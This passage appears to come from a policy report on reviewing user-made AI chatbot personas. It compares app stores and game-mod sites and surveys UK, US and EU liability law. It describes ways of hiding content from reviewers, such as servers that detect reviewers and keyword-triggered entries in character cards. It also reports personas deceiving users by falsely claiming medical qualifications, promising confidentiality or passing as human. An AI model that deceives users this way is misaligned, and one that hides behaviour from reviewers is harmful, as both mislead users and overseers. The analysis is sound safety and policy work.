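Apple rejected 23% of submissions, but mostly for reasons that don't apply to personas. It cited its performance rules, which cover crashes and unfinished features as well as misleading descriptions, in about 1.35 million rejections. It cited its safety rules in only 151,159, or 7%. Apple can cite several rules in a single rejection. The 23% rejection rate is therefore very weak evidence about how well the store keeps out harmful content.

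Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud and 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps, which together make up nearly 98% of removals. It removed 360 for sexual content and 241, or about one app in 9,000, under its rule on user-generated content. Total removals were twice the 82,509 that AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown* gives for the year before, but because the count includes so many outdated apps, the rise doesn't show that the store became more dangerous or that Apple became better at finding danger.

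Apple restored only 1.6% of the apps whose removal developers appealed, and says most of the cases involved fraud or illegality. That may well be true, but Apple decides both the removals and the appeals, so the low rate can't show that it seldom makes mistakes. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records only 48 complaints in the year to July 2025 under a separate procedure for businesses in the EU. They took slightly under four days on average.

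More encouragingly, the 387,087 approvals after rejection suggest that rejection often works as a request for a correction. A persona platform could treat most first rejections that way.

Google publishes less data. It reported blocking more than 1.75 million apps that broke its policies in 2025 and banning more than 80,000 developer accounts. Without the number of submissions, readers can't calculate a rejection rate from those figures.

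### Apps that get past review

Neither company's counts include the harmful apps that its reviewers missed. The best recent evidence on missed apps concerns "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs and which both stores ban. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) describes a test with four accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy. Each store had two of the accounts, one with parental controls on and one without. The testers searched for 14 terms, downloaded the first 15 apps from each search, and tried them on AI-generated pictures of women.

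The testers found 135 apps that could undress people or put them into sexual videos, and each account could download dozens of them, with or without parental controls. Both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", so the testers must have found the apps through the more ordinary terms on their list, such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor". Both stores based age ratings on what developers declared, so a parent who allowed only apps rated for 13-year-olds was relying on the developers' honesty.

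The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads in total. Many are presumably general photo and video tools that will also undress people, so the total doesn't measure how many people were looking for nudify apps. The test also can't show what share of all apps break the rules, because the testers went looking for offenders. It does show that a reviewer who tries only the advertised feature may miss a banned one, which the testers found by uploading a picture and asking for it.

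Some developers hide the banned feature from reviewers. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes an investigation by the magazine WIRED into more than 400 connected apps and web domains, many of which posed as language tutors or workout coaches. After a download, the app sent details such as the user's location and language to the developer's server. The server replied with either the explicit version or the innocent one that Apple's reviewers would have seen. Arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms seems to have been one trigger for the explicit version.

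Apple calls this bait-and-switch. According to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, Apple added rule 2.5.19 against it in October 2026, and developers who break the rule can lose their accounts as well as their apps. Tsai is unimpressed, since Apple had already banned hidden features, and argues that app review can't defend against the trick at all. That seems right for review before publication. A stiffer penalty may deter some developers, but it doesn't help reviewers see what a server will send after approval.

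A persona platform is in a better position here than Apple because it stores the definition and runs the model, so a creator can't ordinarily show one text to the reviewer and another to users. But if a persona is connected to an outside service, that service can detect a reviewer, as those servers did. Platforms should test such personas from accounts that look like ordinary users', both before and after approval.

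Removal is also more effective for a persona than for an app. When the stores took down nudify apps during the investigation, the copies on the test phones kept working. A persona that runs on its platform's servers stops working for everyone as soon as the platform withdraws it.

### Who answers for the personas inside an app

Apple doesn't try to read a persona platform's whole catalogue, which no store could do. Its rule 4.7 covers software that an app offers but that isn't built into it, such as mini games, plug-ins and chatbots. The developer is responsible for all of it, and Apple can reject the app if even one chatbot breaks a rule. The app must filter objectionable material, let users report content and block abusive users. It must also identify anything that exceeds the app's age rating and keep under-age users away from it.

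Another rule, 1.2.1, covers apps full of material by "creators" who aren't developers, and Apple treats that material as user-generated content. A persona could come under either 1.2.1 or 4.7, since it is a chatbot that somebody made by filling in a form. The duties are much the same under both, except that 4.7 also requires an index of the software on offer, with links to every item. Character.AI has discontinued the index that Kieserman and colleagues used. If Apple enforced the requirement for personas and the index were public, outside researchers could again check a catalogue without crawling it.

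Apple tightened its general rule on user-generated content twice in 2026. Since 8 June, according to ConductAtlas, Apple has explicitly required developers to remove content that breaks its guidelines or their own standards. If Apple finds such content, it asks the developer to remove it and send an improvement plan. It can take the app down until things improve, or immediately in egregious cases. In October, Apple added sexual images of people who haven't consented, including AI-generated ones, to the material that apps with user-generated content must prevent and remove.

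The app store reviews the app and leaves the platform to review the personas inside it. The platform is better placed to do this because it can read every definition and chat log. But Apple mostly requires that certain tools exist. An app must have "a method for filtering objectionable material", and the rule sets no standard for how much the filter has to catch. Character.AI's basic filter for slurs would arguably satisfy the wording. For age limits, Apple accepts a declared age, even though a child can give a false one.

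Other rules would be far too strict if read literally. Chatbots inside an app have to comply with all of Apple's guidelines, which prohibit realistic portrayals of people being killed and anything "just plain creepy". That would rule out many villains on role-play services, including the court poisoner. Apple evidently doesn't enforce the rules that way, so a platform can't tell from the text which villains would put its app at risk.

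The same duties apply to companies of very different sizes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app called AICHIKI from Romania with his wife. They read the flagged content themselves, which he described as "all kinds of crazy stuff". He also thought stronger age verification would only drive users away. A store that leaves persona review to app developers may be relying on teams this small, with a commercial reason to be lenient.

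### Apple's removal of Talkie

In November 2026 Apple removed the persona app Talkie from its store worldwide. The Australian online-safety regulator eSafety notes that Talkie belongs to the Chinese AI company MiniMax and lets anyone create a chatbot. The app had 11 million monthly users, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026).

ABC News and the Bureau had gathered accounts from parents in Australia and the US who found sexual and abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters. Apple removed the app, citing sexual content, after the reporters asked it for comment, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Both stores had listed the app as adults-only, but thousands of children had reportedly used it.

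According to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the app launched in 2023. Its catalogue was available for much of the next three years before journalists asked what children were seeing, a question a store reviewer could have asked earlier. Google Play still offered the app that Tuesday, and people had downloaded it from there more than 50 million times.

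Removing an app is a powerful but crude sanction. New iPhone users lost access to every persona in the Talkie app, including harmless ones such as French tutors as well as predators, but anyone could still use the service's website. People who already had the app could probably keep using it, if it continued to work after removal as the nudify apps did. Apple cannot remove a single persona. It can only threaten the company that can, and the threat does little if Apple learns about a catalogue of harmful personas from the press.

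### Three ways to run a mod catalogue

Mod sites have to deal with the contents directly, and they have settled on quite different arrangements.

On Steam Workshop, owned by the games company Valve, each game's developer chooses how mods reach players. The developer can make mods available as soon as their makers upload them, or let players view and vote on submissions but add only the ones it picks to the game. Picking submissions is practical because a game needs only a few new hats or swords at a time. Persona platforms could use both approaches, with software checking an open catalogue and people choosing every entry on the front page.

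Nexus Mods, an independent website, publishes mods without a moderator reviewing them first. It scans uploads for viruses, and moderators, some of them volunteers, handle reports. The site hosts mods for thousands of games, so nobody on the staff could install and play them all.

Roblox is closer to a persona platform because its users build games that run only inside Roblox's software. The company checks uploaded pictures and sounds before other players encounter them, and creators fill in a questionnaire that produces a maturity label. Because Roblox hosts everything, it can withdraw a game from all players at once, while Nexus Mods can't take back a file that someone has downloaded.

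Mods often depend on other mods, so removing one can break many. In July 2021 Nexus Mods announced that it would archive files instead of permanently deleting them when their authors asked. It was introducing "collections", lists of mods that install together, and a single deleted file could stop a whole list from working. Authors who objected had until 5 August to have all their files deleted, and some left.

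Although personas seldom depend on each other, people come to depend on them. An archive of this kind might suit minor violations, such as careless use of somebody's artwork. The platform would hide the persona from new users and let existing users continue with the last approved version. Archiving would be a bad response to a persona that encourages fasting, because its existing users are the people most at risk.

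Age ratings fit mods as awkwardly as they fit personas, because a rating board rates the game the publisher submits and players then change it. In May 2006 the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which rates games in North America, raised *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* from Teen to Mature. One reason was gore that the original submission hadn't adequately shown. The other was artwork for topless female characters, which the publisher had left locked in the game's files and a mod made visible.

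The board could hold the publisher responsible because the artwork was on the disc. Similarly, a persona that produces erotica uses the base model's existing ability to write it, whoever wrote the persona. But nobody can list everything a language model might write, as they could the pictures on a disc. A board that applied the *Oblivion* reasoning to personas would have to give every persona on the same model the same rating.

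### A malware outbreak and a row about flags

In June 2023 players discovered malware, later named fractureiser, in mods for the game *Minecraft*. Attackers had put it into files on CurseForge, a large mod site, and on a sister site for server plug-ins. Some of the files came from new accounts and others from established authors' accounts that the attackers had taken over. Popular bundles of mods spread the infection further.

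An infected mod downloaded more programs when the game started. These stole saved passwords and logins for Microsoft, Discord and *Minecraft*, and replaced cryptocurrency addresses that the player had copied, so that payments would go to the attackers. They also inserted the malware into other Java program files on the computer, including any mods. A mod author whose computer was infected could therefore publish the malware again without knowing.

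Some infected files dated from April, so the outbreak had gone unnoticed for weeks. After players reported the problem, volunteers analyzed the malware and published instructions for finding and deleting it. CurseForge removed the files, banned the accounts involved and released a detection tool. The attackers' server went offline.

Most of this couldn't happen with a persona. A *Minecraft* mod is a program with the same access to the computer as the player, whereas a persona without connected tools only produces text. It can ask the user for a password, but it can't take one from the browser.

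Someone who stole the account of one of Character.AI's most followed creators could rewrite hundreds of popular definitions in an afternoon. Established creators' records justify some trust, and platforms are tempted to review their work less strictly. That trust should lapse when an account suddenly edits fifty personas from a new device.

The volunteers could respond quickly because anyone can inspect a mod's code. Publishing persona definitions, which most platforms hide, would similarly let users help review them, but it would also make them easier to copy.

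In August 2022 a user uploaded a mod for *Marvel's Spider-Man Remastered* that replaced the rainbow pride flags in the game's New York with American ones. The dispute over it had no technical side. Nexus Mods deleted the mod and banned both the uploader's main account and the throwaway account created to post it. The site's owner said that the site favoured inclusivity and that the throwaway account suggested the uploader wanted to provoke people, and told those who disagreed to go elsewhere. ModDB, another large site, also removed the mod.

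A reviewer who looked only at the file would have found a harmless texture change. Whether the removal was right depends on what kind of site the owners of Nexus Mods want, and no classifier can decide that for them. The owners at least stated their reason openly. Users of a persona platform would probably prefer an honest "we don't want this here" to a vague reference to safety, and creators could then decide whether to stay. The moderators' inference about motive from the use of a second account was less secure, because people also use second accounts when they fear harassment.

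### Personas that travel as files

A mod usually works with only one game, but a persona can move between services because its definition is mostly ordinary text that almost any language model can act on. Hobbyists have standardised these definitions in a file format called the character card. Chub AI distributes the cards, and SillyTavern reads them.

A card usually looks like a portrait of the character. It is a normal PNG image, with the persona's text stored in a part of the file that image viewers ignore. When someone drags the picture into a compatible program, it extracts the text and sets up the persona. A website that re-compresses uploaded pictures may strip the text out.

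The second version of the format, from 2023, specifies what the program should do with each part:

| Part of the card | Where the text goes |
|---|---|
| Description, personality and scenario | Into the model's input, usually near the start |
| First message and alternative greetings | The opening of a new chat |
| System prompt | In place of the user's own general instructions, unless the user changes this |
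| Post-history instructions | After the latest messages, just before the reply |
| Character book | Into the input only when the chat contains a chosen keyword |
| Creator's notes | To the human reader only |

The creator of a card therefore gets more control than someone who fills in a description on a website. The card can supply both the system prompt and the last text in the prompt before the model answers. A hosted platform would normally reserve at least one of those places for itself.

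The character book is particularly hard to check with behavioural tests. Suppose Old Tam's card includes an entry under the keyword "wreck" that describes drowned sailors in gruesome detail. A tester could talk to Tam for an hour about puffins, tides and the kettle without the entry ever reaching the model. A dishonest creator could choose a keyword that only members of one community use. Reading the definition works better here, because anyone who opens the file can see the entry.

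After downloading a card, a user can run it on a home computer with an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download). No platform sees the conversation, and the user can pick a model that refuses very little. There is no report button or age check, and neither the card's creator nor the site that hosted it can withdraw the copy. The card contains the persona but none of the instructions, filters or ratings that an earlier platform had added.

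A site that distributes cards therefore has to check them before download, mostly by reading the definition. This makes Graphika's findings about Chub AI more serious, because moderators there could have rejected thousands of personas based on their labels alone and had no chance to intervene after the download.

A service that imports cards should review each one as a new persona, even if another site has approved it, because the new service may run a different model.

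### How far the comparisons hold

| | App | Game mod | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Mostly fixed in each version, unless a server changes it | Mostly fixed for each version of the game | Varies with the user's messages, the chat's history and the model |
| Technical isolation | The phone restricts what it can reach | From full access to the computer (*Minecraft*) to a closed environment (Roblox) | Produces only text, unless the creator connects tools |
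| Creator's identity | A registered, paying developer | Usually a pseudonym | Usually a pseudonym |
| Cost of a copy | A new build and another review | Minutes, to upload the file again | Seconds, to paste the text |
| Portability | One operating system | Usually one game | Almost any language model |
| Who can test it | Anyone with the phone, though not the developer's server | Anyone with the game, who can often read the files too | Anyone can chat, but usually only the platform can read everything |

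The most important difference is that a persona's behaviour varies more than an app's. Approval is therefore weaker evidence of how a persona will behave, even if the reviewer was equally careful.

The stores' approach to copies doesn't suit persona sites well either. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) quotes a rule under which Apple refuses new dating, flashlight and fortune-telling apps unless they are meaningfully different from existing ones. That is reasonable when each app takes a reviewer's time and one flashlight app does much the same thing as another. On a role-play site, a user may have written yet another jealous boyfriend to suit a particular mood, and most creators have only a handful of readers. A narrower rule would still help with people who publish in bulk, such as the builder who made 97 GPTs in four hours.

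Apple's rule about listings is easier to adopt. An app's icon, screenshots and preview have to suit a four-year-old, even if the app itself is for adults. Persona platforms could apply a similar rule to names, pictures and any greeting that appears before the age check. That would cover the disturbing greetings that under-18s could still read on Character.AI after it banned them from chatting. The rule wouldn't make any conversation safer, but a reviewer could enforce it just by looking at the page.

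Apple also asks for more proof of identity when an app could do more harm. Healthcare and banking apps should come from the organisation that provides the service, not an individual developer. A drug dose calculator must come from a manufacturer, hospital, university or similar body, or have a regulator's approval.

A persona platform could reserve real health advice for verified providers in the same way and leave everyone else free to write fictional doctors. Dr Hale, the village doctor, would still be allowed, provided that the persona drops the pretence when someone sincerely asks. Verifying a provider's identity would offer less assurance than it does in the App Store, though, because a hospital writes only a persona's instructions, and the base model could still give a patient the wrong dose. With a dose calculator, the hospital can check the formula, and the calculator will apply it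 every time.

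## Who is legally responsible for a persona

If a hospital's persona told a patient the wrong dose, a court would have to decide who was legally responsible for the reply. The hospital wrote the definition, the base model generated the words, and the platform ran the conversation. The court could treat the reply as the hospital's content, which would make the platform a host, like a forum where somebody posts bad advice. It could also treat the reply as the platform's defective product, or hold both the hospital and the platform responsible.

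The law may also treat a persona's definition and its replies differently. The creator of the Dr Hale persona wrote that Hale had spent forty years in a village practice, but the base model generated the "yes" when a worried user asked whether Hale was really qualified.

OpenAI's terms make the builder of a custom GPT responsible for its output, but they don't stop an injured user from suing OpenAI. Claimants also have little reason to sue a creator who is pseudonymous and uninsured. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI personas. She sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, but no persona creators.

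### Shared and private personas in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and content harmful to children. It applies mainly to "user-to-user" services, where people can encounter what other users share. The regulator Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains how the Act applies to personas. Ofcom published it soon after the discovery of personas of two dead girls.

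According to Ofcom, a site is user-to-user if people can create chatbots there and make them available to others. Any text, images or videos that those chatbots produce count as user-generated content, and the UK's Online Safety Act regulates them just as it regulates a person's posts.

This result is slightly odd, because Dr Hale's creator never sees the persona's replies. But it stops a platform from arguing that the Act doesn't apply because no human wrote the words. The letter gives the regulator's reading, which a platform could still challenge in court.

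The platform has to assess the risks, take proportionate measures against them and make it easy to report illegal material. Ofcom's draft codes also called for well-resourced moderation and swift removal of illegal content. The Act covers both definitions and replies, so a platform that reviewed every definition but ignored the conversations would miss much of the regulated content.

Under the Act, a platform's duty to remove a persona of a dead child depends on whether the content is illegal or, for younger users, harmful to children. A polite persona of Molly Russell might offend people without being illegal or harmful to children, in which case the strongest rule against it would be the platform's own.

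According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. A companion app with a single company-made character could meet all three conditions. The same promise to support a user's fast might therefore be regulated content on Character.AI but not in that app.

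The gap may also exist within a single platform. If a teenager writes a cruel "coach" persona and keeps it private, no other user can encounter its replies, so they may not count as user-generated content even though the Act covers the platform.

In December 2025 Ofcom was supporting the government as it considered changes to the law. In February 2026 the government announced that it would make all AI chatbot providers comply with the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. This would help with chatbots that encourage suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK. It would help less with companions that approve of drinking to cope or skipping dinner, since much of that is probably legal.

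Ofcom can already act on pornography, whether or not users share anything. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the age checks of Novi, which runs an AI companion service. An investigation doesn't mean that Ofcom has found a breach.

### The Garcia ruling

The United States has no equivalent of the Online Safety Act, so American courts have mostly dealt with personas in injury lawsuits. The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the court made no findings about what Character.AI did or whether it caused Setzer's death.

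Garcia alleged that user-made personas rely mainly on the company's programming and training data, although the creator's text influences them. Rodriguez and colleagues found something similar when they compared custom GPTs with their base models. In a future trial, each side could run the same prompts with and without the persona's definition to support its argument about how much the creator contributed.

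The company argued that its personas' output was speech, which its users had a constitutional right to receive. The judge agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its personas to video-game characters without explaining what makes a language model's words expressive. The judge also cited a Supreme Court justice's doubts about whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI model.

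That reasoning applies better to the model's replies than to users' persona definitions. A person who writes a concentration-camp guard for a historical drama has chosen what to express, and a court could protect that text without protecting everything the model adds.

The company also argued that its app was a service, so the law on defective products didn't apply. The judge held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of allegation:

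| About the app's design | About what the personas said |
|---|---|
| It didn't confirm users' ages | Sexual conversations with a 14-year-old |
| It had no way to report problems | Remarks about suicide |
| Its personas imitated human habits such as stuttering | |
| Users couldn't exclude indecent content | |

The judge accepted that the conversations may have been what harmed Setzer, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This reasoning makes many claims possible to argue, because a lawyer can describe almost any harmful reply as the result of a missing filter. But Goldman, a law professor, suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give claimants false hope.

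Suppliers may face claims too. The judge allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the company by providing computing services tailored to its needs. A business that supplies a persona platform with a customised model could face a similar claim.

No trial tested any of this. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the settlements covered Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The case finally ended in October, according to Jones's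 *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026). Other courts may find the 2025 ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Does Section 230 protect a persona platform?

Section 230 is a 1996 US law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. The protection doesn't cover information the service helped to create or develop. A persona definition is much like an ordinary user's post, so a platform that only displays one is probably protected. The persona's replies are harder to classify, because the platform's software generates them from the creator's text and the user's messages.

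The closest comparison may be two rulings about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. The same judge decided both on 24 March 2026, and Goldman (2026) describes them in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, the claimants alleged that scammers typed a message into Meta's advertising tool, which used AI to produce more text and images. Meta argued that the scammers were responsible for the content. The judge accepted that the tool wouldn't have produced the words without the scammers' input, but held that the "language is still the creation of Meta", so Section 230 didn't block the case at that stage.

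In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the claimants complained that Facebook's algorithms had spread scammers' advertisements. The judge dismissed the case because Meta had only promoted what other people had written.

If courts applied the same reasoning to personas, the result would depend on which part of the service caused the harm:

| What the platform did | Likely position under this reasoning |
|---|---|
| Displayed a creator's defamatory description of a neighbour | Protected |
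| Recommended that persona on its front page | Protected |
| Generated a new false accusation about the neighbour in a chat | Not protected |
| Generated a variation on the creator's greeting that made the accusation worse | Probably not protected for the added words |

Section 230 doesn't protect the creator's own words in any of these cases. Losing that protection doesn't by itself make the platform liable, because the neighbour would still have to prove defamation. The judge dismissed *Bouck* in June for reasons related to federal securities law.

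Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning will spread. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least early in a case. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, argues that Section 230 can extend to generative AI platforms, citing earlier decisions that favoured content-neutral algorithms. That argument seems stronger for search and recommendations than for a persona's replies, since a recommendation doesn't change the creator's words.

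Congress hasn't settled who is legally responsible for a persona. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it.

### What the states allege

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026. It was the first state to bring a case over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the service lacked effective age checks, parental controls and adequate content filtering. The state also brought claims under its data-protection law and is seeking damages and a court order requiring changes, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

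Pennsylvania's medical board took a narrower approach on 1 May. Bot Mutiny reports that the board alleged that a persona had presented itself as a licensed doctor. A case like this requires only evidence of what the persona claimed, not a general theory about whether companions are safe. It might still matter whether the claim came from the creator or the model.

Several other states had been investigating Character.AI since Garcia's lawsuit. They found what they call potential violations and tried to agree on terms with the company, but failed. Their complaints have different legal standing:

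| Source of the complaint | What it alleges | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and other families | Defective design and harm to children | Settled; no finding of liability |
| Kentucky | Inadequate age checks and filtering; misuse of children's data | Lawsuit; allegations only |
| Pennsylvania's medical board | A persona posed as a licensed doctor | An allegation, as of the states' October notice |
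| Coalition of 40 attorneys general | Personas posing as professionals; minors' exposure to sex, violence and self-harm | "Potential" violations; a notice to the bankruptcy court, not a lawsuit |

The coalition's notice also includes a test by two consumer groups. According to Jones, a persona posing as a therapist promised a tester that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". This was untrue, because the company used people's chats to train its models. The persona's creator may not have written that promise, since a model imitating a therapist could easily produce it.

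### Laws on companion chatbots

Some states have passed new laws rather than wait for courts to apply older ones. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

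California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For users they know are minors, operators must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

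Both laws put these duties on the operator of the service, so a platform can't pass them to whoever wrote the persona. Most of the duties also concern the conversation rather than the persona's definition. Even if nothing were wrong with Rosa's definition, the platform would break New York's law if it never reminded the man that she was an AI.

Another California law, AB 489, took effect on the same day in January. It bars developers and deployers of AI from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Platforms can search for those titles in names, taglines and greetings when they review definitions, but a search alone can't establish whether a persona presented as a doctor is misleading or plainly fictional.

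### The EU's separate rules for hosts and AI systems

In the European Union, several laws apply to different parts of the same persona. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 17 February 2024, a host isn't liable for illegal information that it stores at a user's request if it doesn't know about the illegality and acts quickly once it does. A public persona definition is a good example of information stored at a user's request.

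A persona's reply fits the host's exemption less well, because the user didn't supply it and the creator never saw it. The Act was written with posts and listings in mind and has no specific rule for text that a platform's own model generates from a creator's instructions. A platform would be unwise to assume that the exemption covers replies.

The Act also normally requires a host that removes a persona to tell its creator why. Larger platforms must offer creators an internal appeal and not leave the decision to software alone. Platforms open to minors must protect minors' privacy, safety and security, although the Act exempts most small companies from the additional duties it places on online platforms.

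The AI Act regulates the system that produces the reply. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting their age or disability. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A platform that offers a chatbot under its own name is normally the provider. A hobbyist who writes characters generally isn't even a "deployer", because that term excludes personal, non-professional use.

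A definition that tells Rosa to pass as human therefore creates a problem for the platform. A permanent on-screen notice might satisfy Article 50, but that is harder to argue if the persona contradicts the notice for a month.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also answers part of the question that the Florida court faced, because it treats software as a product. It covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Its preamble excludes information as such, including the content of media files and e-books. Courts may therefore have to distinguish between a defective app and the words it delivers, much as in *Garcia*.

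### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which raises the question of what happens to these duties when a platform changes hands. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court document in which the company cited high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company didn't say how much each had contributed, so it is unclear how far poor moderation was to blame.

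Two days later, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they wanted from any buyer. As Bot Mutiny reports, their conditions included:

- age checks that don't rely only on a stated birth date, and limits on minors' open-ended chats;
- removal of personas that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys;
- safeguards for users in crisis;
- no use of chats for training beyond what users, or their parents, had validly agreed to;
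- a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale;
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether personas are human.

Removing professional personas is the condition that most directly concerns definitions. It would presumably apply to the popular Psychologist persona, since the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) includes personas that present themselves as psychologists among the states' concerns.

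The states' nine conditions were requests, and Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the template contract the company filed on 5 November. Any protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reports that the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert, to examine what the sale would mean for users. By then the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia.

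At the December auction, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.ai's app, brand and AI models. Giella reports that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors is backing it. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million. The court has yet to approve either sale, but the company expects to complete both around 31 December.

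*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* states that users' personas and chat histories will move to the new owner with the app, except those from accounts identified as under 18. The company says the buyer will uphold its safety standards. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of existing claims, as far as the law allows. The buyer could therefore acquire a persona without liability for what the persona told users before the sale, but would still be responsible for running it lawfully after taking over.

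### What the rules reward

These laws give platforms different reasons to spend money on definitions or on replies:

| Rule | Reason to review definitions | Reason to control replies |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, for shared personas | Strong | Strong |
| Section 230, if courts follow *Bouck* | Weak, since the platform is probably protected anyway | Strong |
| Product liability after *Garcia* | Moderate, as one possible safeguard | Strong |
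| New York and California companion laws | Weak | Strong |
| Rules on professional titles | Strong | Strong |
| EU Digital Services Act | Strong once the platform knows of a problem | Uncertain |

Overall, the rules give platforms more reason to control a persona's replies than its definition. That fits the evidence that many harmful replies come from the base model, but it means platforms face little legal pressure to remove some bad definitions. For example, an American platform faces little risk for displaying a tasteless persona of a murder victim unless another law makes the persona unlawful.

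Companies sometimes worry that looking for problems will increase their liability, because they could no longer claim ignorance. American law once justified this worry. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the next year largely to reverse that result. Courts have since usually let platforms keep Section 230's protection even after being told about unlawful posts, so reviewing a creator's text adds little legal risk in the United States.

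The risk is greater for replies that Section 230 may not cover. Suppose a platform's tests show Dr Hale claiming a medical licence and the platform leaves him unchanged. If a user later follows his advice and comes to harm, the test record would help prove that the company knew of the danger. It is therefore sensible for the platform to record both the result and what it did about it.

The EU's rules are clearer. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host doesn't lose its exemption from liability merely because it investigates its own service in good faith. But if it finds an illegal definition and does nothing, it can lose the exemption for that definition. In the UK, Ofcom similarly expects services to remove illegal content quickly once they have identified it.

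Choosing not to look at content also carries legal risk. In *Bouck*, Meta answered the claim that it should have spotted an obvious scam by pointing out that software had reviewed the advertisement. The judge called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman objects that the judge skipped the difficult question of when a machine's output counts as a company's knowledge.

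In the earlier example of a million personas, most of the flags were wrong. If a court treated every flag as knowledge, it would push the platform to delete every flagged persona, including acceptable ones, or to stop running the check. A court would do better to ask whether the platform had a reasonable way of choosing which flags a person should examine first, and whether it acted on what that person found.

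## Whether persona review scales or moves the risk

A platform has to decide which personas to check before it can choose which flags a person should examine. Whether it can afford to check every persona is a separate question from whether doing so would reduce harm, since an inexpensive check can still achieve little.

### What ten million reviews would cost

Blake and colleagues put Character.AI's catalogue at more than ten million personas, so ten million is a reasonable basis for estimating the cost of review. The test of 782 custom GPTs in *Towards Safer Chatbots* cost $10.06. At that rate, a five-prompt test of ten million personas would cost about $129,000. A five-minute human review of each would take some 830,000 hours, a year's full-time work for about 460 people, and cost $12.5 million in wages.

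The $129,000 covers writing the prompts and judging the replies, but not generating the replies. Suppose each prompt, including the persona definition, is 1,000 tokens (the word fragments companies charge for) and each reply is 300. At the GPT-4o prices that Rodriguez and colleagues used, generating the replies would add $275,000. The software would then cost about $404,000, although a platform with its own model might pay less.

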